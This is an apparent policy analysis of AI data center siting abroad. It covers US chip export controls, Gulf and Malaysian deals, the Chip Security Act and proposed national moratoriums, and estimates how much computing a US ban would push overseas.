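Smaller demands make more sense for the host. If it doubled the price of electricity from 4 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site using 7 TWh a year would pay another $280 million annually. That is less than 1% of what the site cost, so the owner would object but pay. A new tax would work the same way. Brookings is more concerned that a host could threaten a shutdown in a diplomatic dispute, and that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the sites.

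Washington would usually respond by stopping exports, which works slowly. If 5% of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, 81% are still running after four years. A company that runs its own cluster can also keep using the software it has, though without security fixes. The export ban's effect grows as rivals get better chips. An American operator that still controlled the systems could lock out users and delete the model weights remotely the same day.

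Having American companies run a data center abroad gives the US government more control over the site. But it also makes a threat to cut off chips less believable, because stopping exports to a site full of American companies, like the Abu Dhabi campus, would hurt those companies too. The US government could also freeze Emirati assets in the United States, which are probably worth far more than a data center.

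Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States should use its position as the only large supplier of high-end chips to get concessions from Gulf governments, which could, for instance, limit their investments in Chinese AI and replace Chinese cloud providers. The UAE's government services platform was running on Tencent's cloud, and Aramco's venture fund had joined a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, the Chinese lab now called Z.AI.

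Malaysia's response to Washington shows that this kind of pressure can work. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed and couldn't see which law it would use, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Washington announced its new chip restrictions within days, and by November 19 AsiaOne reported that Malaysia was investigating the company.

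### Surveillance, labor and what residents can contest

RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf governments could use American chips for surveillance and repression. According to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*, Gulf states consider mass biometric surveillance of the public in real time essential to internal security, while the European AI Act bans it. But recognizing faces takes little computing. If one chip can handle 200 camera feeds, 100,000 cameras need 500 chips, which draw a little over 1 MW. A Gulf state could manage that without a large campus. Large campuses matter more for heavier work, such as having language models read a whole population's messages.

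Export status may matter more for surveillance than the size of a data center campus. The Federal Register notice that let the UAE's government agencies buy AI chips without a license also made them eligible for a license exception covering goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons, including police equipment. BIS considers human rights when it reviews license applications for such goods, but exports under an exception don't go through that review. The notice attaches no human rights or labor conditions.

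Migrants do most of the construction work in the Gulf. Their residence permits usually depend on an employer, and the UAE doesn't allow trade unions, so a worker who complains about wages or heat can lose the right to stay. Malaysia also relies heavily on migrant builders, though unions are legal there.

Residents' power to object varies just as much. In the United States, some counties have halted new data centers, and some state legislatures are considering statewide bans. Indian electricity regulators hold public hearings on prices. Kenya's constitution requires public participation, and courts have suspended projects that ignored it. In Johor, protesters and local councils have influenced the conditions for building. An Emirati resident has no comparable way to contest a campus's water use or electricity price, and where the state subsidizes the power, the cost doesn't appear on household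 bills. This is partly why the Gulf issues permits quickly.

### Proposed conditions and published agreements

Several of the conditions that American analysts propose have appeared in rules that no longer exist, or in agreements that nobody has published:

| Condition | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American operation | BIS exempts named American companies in the UAE and all American companies in the five listed countries. The reported four-fifths share in Abu Dhabi is not in a published text. |
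| Customer checks | The UAE promised them in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence". |
| Audits | Microsoft can reportedly audit G42. BIS has not published its own terms for G42 and Humain. |
| Chip location checks | In the defense bill before Congress, but not in a published agreement with a host. |
| Caps on the share abroad | Only in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule. |
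| Security standard for weights | In draft analysis only. |

Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reports that G42 will manage its chips under its own compliance framework, which US officials approved. Outsiders can't judge how strict the framework is. BIS may also struggle to enforce the rules, since audits in Riyadh or Johor need inspectors who can travel there. The agency lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to the American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, which recommends that Congress raise the budget from $171 million to about $303 million.

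The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is less worried about data centers in the Gulf than supporters of caps are. CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centers there, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the American lead in computing. These safeguards would limit a host country's total computing capacity, but not how much of their own capacity American companies could place abroad.

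Location checks have come closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on a voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). An earlier draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can count the chips on site, or an American company that controls them can certify that they are all there. A chip can also respond to a signal from a trusted server, and the response time limits how far away it can be. At the speed of light in fiber, a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

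The chip industry's trade association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster is the only source for this claim, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new vulnerability to exploit.

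Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so an operator could hide violations before the inspectors came. More fundamentally, location checks show where a chip is but not who is renting it.

### Host governments' objections

RUSI writes that Gulf governments want to control their own computing power, data and cloud services without relying on foreign platforms. American ownership and strict licensing work against that aim. ECFR reports that the 2023 license requirement caused "great frustration" among Gulf policymakers. It expects Gulf states to keep their technology ties with China and present themselves as neutral ground. India's data center policy also treats domestic hosting as a matter of national interest.

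The objection is fair because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, a government that pays for local data centers doesn't gain control of them if foreign companies run them. Washington is asking even more of the UAE, because it wants the UAE's leading AI company to become American. In public, though, the UAE government has welcomed the terms. Ambassador Al Otaiba called the conditional chip approval of November 2025 "another milestone" in a trusted partnership, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

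Malaysia has accepted the American rules but wants evidence before it acts on American accusations. Johari said he had received no proof that tenants had illegally re-exported chips and asked to see the shipping manifests. His ministry is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data center to disclose its operator, location and number of chips. Malaysian officials could then check such accusations against their own records, but the US government would still decide who receives future chip shipments.

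## The cases compared: how much AI computing could move abroad

No country outside the United States yet offers an American company spare power, easy access to chips and a working gigawatt site all at once. The table compares the five countries already described and adds Thailand, because developers who might have built in Johor are asking about it.

| Country | Power available within two years | Main grid weakness | Chip license for an American company | Deal with Washington | Announced capacity | Operating capacity |
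|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 1 GW | Summer peaks, and plants within range of Iranian missiles | No for eight named companies, yes for others | May 2025 framework, A:5 status in July 2026 | 5 GW campus | None at the campus, where 200 MW is in testing |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 GW or more | Summer peaks, lines to the sites | Yes | Approval of 35,000 chips for Humain, November 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030 (Humain) | Under 50 MW (Humain) |
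| Malaysia | 1 to 2 GW | Full substations, too few gas plants after 2028 | No, with monthly reports | Trade agreement, October 2025, without a chip quota | 8.3 GW under contract | 1.1 GW drawn in April 2026 |
| Thailand | Little | Reliance on gas, few new plants | No, with monthly reports | No published chip agreement | Perhaps 0.6 to 3 GW | No comparable total |
| India | 1 GW or more, except on hot evenings | Unfinished transmission lines | No | General promises, February 2026 | 4 GW at two sites | 1.5 GW, all data centers, end of 2025 |
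| Kenya | Up to 100 MW, with batteries | One large load could black out the country | No | None on chips | 100 MW, then 1 GW | None at Olkaria |

Thailand's capacity is estimated from the $23 billion of data center projects it approved in 2025. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost per gigawatt, that would pay for 0.6 GW if the sum includes chips, or about 3 GW if it covers only buildings and electrical equipment, since computers make up about 80% of a data center's cost.

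### What held each country back

US limits on chip exports were the main obstacle only in the UAE, and a bilateral deal removed most of those limits. Power and the war now constrain the campus there. In Saudi Arabia, money and construction speed hold Humain back more than its export license does.

Malaysia's data center industry grew quickly without a deal, and its later trade agreement did not stop BIS from adding a license requirement. American companies are exempt from that requirement, so the grid limits them more. Local protests have not stopped construction.

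Thailand and India lack firm power where the data centers would go. India has tried to compensate with its tax exemption. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the exemption could save the owner of a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the owner would gain by opening the site a year sooner. Kenya's project lacked both guaranteed payments and power, and no chip deal would have supplied either.

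Deals with Washington help most where a country already has electricity to spare, because Washington can lift a chip limit in a day, as it did for the UAE on July 10, 2026, while expanding a power grid takes years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite 30 to 36 months for a typical transmission line between Indian states, not counting disputes over land, and an eight-year delay to a major South Korean line. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive.

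Chip limits can also return in a day, as they did for Malaysian operators in November. A company that builds abroad pays for power lines that last for decades, but its permission to obtain chips may end sooner.

### Where AI computing is now

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15%, but it was based on known clusters instead of customs records, so the two estimates don't show that the American share has fallen.

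Smuggling makes the foreign shares less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. That is nearly 4% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Customs records may assign some of those chips to countries they only passed through, such as Malaysia.

The Institute for Progress once warned that, if trends continued, most new AI capacity would have to be built outside the United States. This has not happened so far, largely because American companies generate power at their own sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. They think American projects would take about as long as German ones without on-site power.

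The largest sites are also in the United States. In late 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 1,246 MW of power for its computers, and Epoch AI listed four more US sites with over 600 MW each. The largest foreign site on its list, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, had 473 MW, 38% as much as Colossus 2. DayOne began as the overseas arm of a Chinese company, so the campus is weak evidence that American companies are moving abroad.

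The largest US sites will probably remain bigger than any foreign site until at least 2028. All five of the largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are in the United States. The largest, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, while Stargate UAE would have at most 1,000 MW by then. The full Abu Dhabi campus would be more than twice the size of the Wisconsin site, but Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction. Its wider database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so it could be missing a large foreign site, most likely in China.

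### Whether a chip sent abroad is one fewer at home

Shortly before the Abu Dhabi deal, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) that selling more chips to Gulf companies would only take those chips away from American businesses. This is true if chips are scarcer than places to run them.

The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) sets out a test that also works for other countries. Making chips for export leaves fewer for American buyers if the exported chips need the same factory capacity or parts as American orders, if those are in short supply, and if American buyers would otherwise have received them. In March 2026 the think tank found that new H200s for China met all three conditions. Memory makers had already sold their output for the whole year, and customers wanted three times as many 3-nanometer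 wafers as TSMC could make.

Making older chips can displace more computing power than those chips provide. Making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that uses the same memory, and those B200s would together have had 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s. By comparison, each GB300 that goes to G42 leaves one fewer for American buyers.

Sending a chip abroad doesn't reduce computing in the United States if no American buyer has room for it. If American companies have 100,000 chips arriving and powered space for 60,000, they can send 40,000 abroad without losing any computing at home until the next building opens. Sending 60,000 would leave 20,000 American places empty. This reasoning requires an industry-wide shortage of space, because Meta might be able to use a chip that Microsoft cannot plug in.

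Rental prices in late 2026 show that chips that are already running are scarce. At $7.19 an hour, a B300 rented all year would earn about $63,000, more than the roughly $50,000 it costs. But a shortage of either chips or power would make rental prices high, so the prices don't show which one is short.

Other evidence suggests that chips are somewhat scarcer than power worldwide. TSMC has no quick solution to the chip shortage, and Johor has powered buildings that may soon lose their Chinese tenants. Chips also usually arrive at the end of construction, so few should be waiting for a building. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power the company's biggest problem, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold its output through 2028.

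So the claim mostly holds today for chips that foreign companies buy, but less so for chips that American companies send to their own sites abroad.

Electricity could soon become the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If they use as much electricity per unit of computing as the chips at Colossus 2, they would draw about 1.7 GW, or 2 GW with cooling. The United States loses less by sending chips abroad when more of them are waiting for electricity at home.

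### Proposals to stop or limit building in the United States

American limits on data centers began locally. By mid-2026, towns and counties had passed 54 of at least 63 proposed moratoriums, according to Debate Arguments, a newsletter citing the research group Good Jobs First. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April. New York's governor signed an order in July that stops large new data centers for up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

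Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion, which corresponds to between 0.3 and 1.3 GW of capacity, depending on whether the figure includes chips. Incentives for developers are also becoming less common in state bills. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11% of recent data center bills would create or increase incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set.

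In July, a national data center moratorium had little support in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Data centers then became a major issue in the midterm elections. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had urged one the week before (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). A law would still need the signature of President Trump, who favors data centers, or enough votes to override his veto.

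The main bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The Senate bill would stop construction and upgrades at any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or racks of at least 20 kilowatts. Work already under way would have to stop, and owners might not be able to replace old chips with new ones.

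The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from job losses and sharing the industry's wealth. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities reject them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly.

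The Senate bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover transfers within such a country, so an operator in Johor could not pass its chips to another operator for AI work. No country is known to have laws that meet all of the bill's conditions, so the ban would probably apply everywhere at first.

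Other proposals would make data centers pay more without banning their construction. The House has passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider making data centers cover the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to require data centers to have their own power source.

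### The argument that limits only push AI abroad

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that even a temporary national moratorium would send investment to places such as the Nordic countries and India. *Resolved*, by Debate Arguments, predicts that computing will move to the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia, but also to American states with looser rules.

Local and state bans mostly move projects within the United States. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute uses this case to argue for a national moratorium. The case is also a reason to doubt that New York's order will send much computing overseas, since a developer can go to Ohio or Texas instead.

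Rules that raise costs would also move less computing abroad than rules that cause delay. For a 100 MW American site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million over the site's life, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. With that delay, the United States would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries they compare, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Their ranking leaves out the war, and a long war would drop the UAE to sixth. Requiring data centers to supply their own power could also cause delay, because large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive.

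A national ban would give companies a much stronger reason to move computing abroad, but how much they could move depends on how quickly other countries can accommodate it.

### If a ban blocked 10 GW at home

Suppose a national ban stops 10 GW of American data centers, including cooling, at the start of 2027. The estimates below assume that:

- The blocked sites would have opened evenly over two years and then stayed at 10 GW.
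- The law has no export provision, BIS keeps its current rules, and it grants the licenses that American companies still need, as in Saudi Arabia.
- The owners still receive the roughly 4 million GB300-class chips the sites would have held and can pay to install them abroad.
- Only capacity that would not otherwise have been built or used counts, so the planned 1 GW at Stargate UAE does not.
- Gas plants ordered after the ban produce nothing within two years but can contribute within five.
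- The Gulf war gets neither much worse nor much better, and host governments and residents accept the extra sites.

The figures are judgments based on each country's spare power, construction record and waiting times, with a plausible range in brackets:

| Destination | Extra capacity after two years | After five years | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1 GW (0.5–1.5) | 1 GW (0.5–2) | Substations, then gas plants |
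| UAE | 0.3 GW (0.1–0.5) | 1 GW (0.2–2) | War, new power plants |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.3 GW (0.1–0.7) | 1 GW (0.3–2.5) | Construction speed, capital |
| India | 0.3 GW (0.1–0.6) | 1.5 GW (0.5–3) | Transmission lines |
| Thailand | 0.1 GW (0–0.2) | 0.5 GW (0–1) | Firm power |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 (0–0.1) | Grid size |
| Canada, the Nordic countries and all others | 1 GW (0.5–2) | 2.5 GW (1.5–5) | Permits and grid connections |
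| **Total** | **3 GW (1.3–5.5)** | **7.5 GW (3–10)** | |

The five-year range stops at 10 GW because the ban displaces only that much. Both ranges are wide because they run from every country doing badly to every country doing well.

Malaysia's early lead comes from space that Chinese tenants may vacate. The last row has the largest uncertainty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that most of the countries they studied take two to three years to bring a site from approval to running chips, so only projects already well advanced would help by the end of 2028. France has four sites near power stations that it says could connect almost immediately. The New Republic reports American interest in Latin America, where land is cheap and renewables supply more than half the electricity.

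Johor grew the fastest of the six countries' main sites, and it took about five years to go from 10 MW to nearly 900 MW, so adding 3 GW worldwide in two years would be fast. Running the full 10 GW at 80% utilization would take 70 terawatt-hours a year, which is nearly 9% of the electricity the Gulf states generated in 2023 but under 4% of India's.

The ban would free some turbines and transformers ordered for American sites, and these could go abroad. But large turbines are built for one grid frequency. Saudi Arabia and Canada use 60 hertz, as the United States does, while the UAE, Malaysia, India and Kenya use 50. Much of the equipment would therefore not help in several of the most likely destinations.

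Delay matters even if most of the capacity eventually moves. Over five years the blocked sites would have provided 10 gigawatt-years while they were opening and 30 afterwards, 40 in total. If foreign capacity grows steadily between the central estimates, it provides:

(3 ÷ 2 × 2) + ((3 + 7.5) ÷ 2 × 3) ≈ 19 gigawatt-years

That is a little under half. The share is about 19% with the low estimates and 72% with the high ones. On these assumptions, a national ban without export limits would push a lot of AI computing abroad, but it would also prevent much of it for years.

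Under the Senate bill's export provision, foreign sites could keep the chips they already had, but almost none of the 4 million chips could move abroad with the blocked projects. Chinese suppliers could not replace those chips soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Congress passed the moratorium but dropped the export provision to win votes, offshoring would become the main way around the law.
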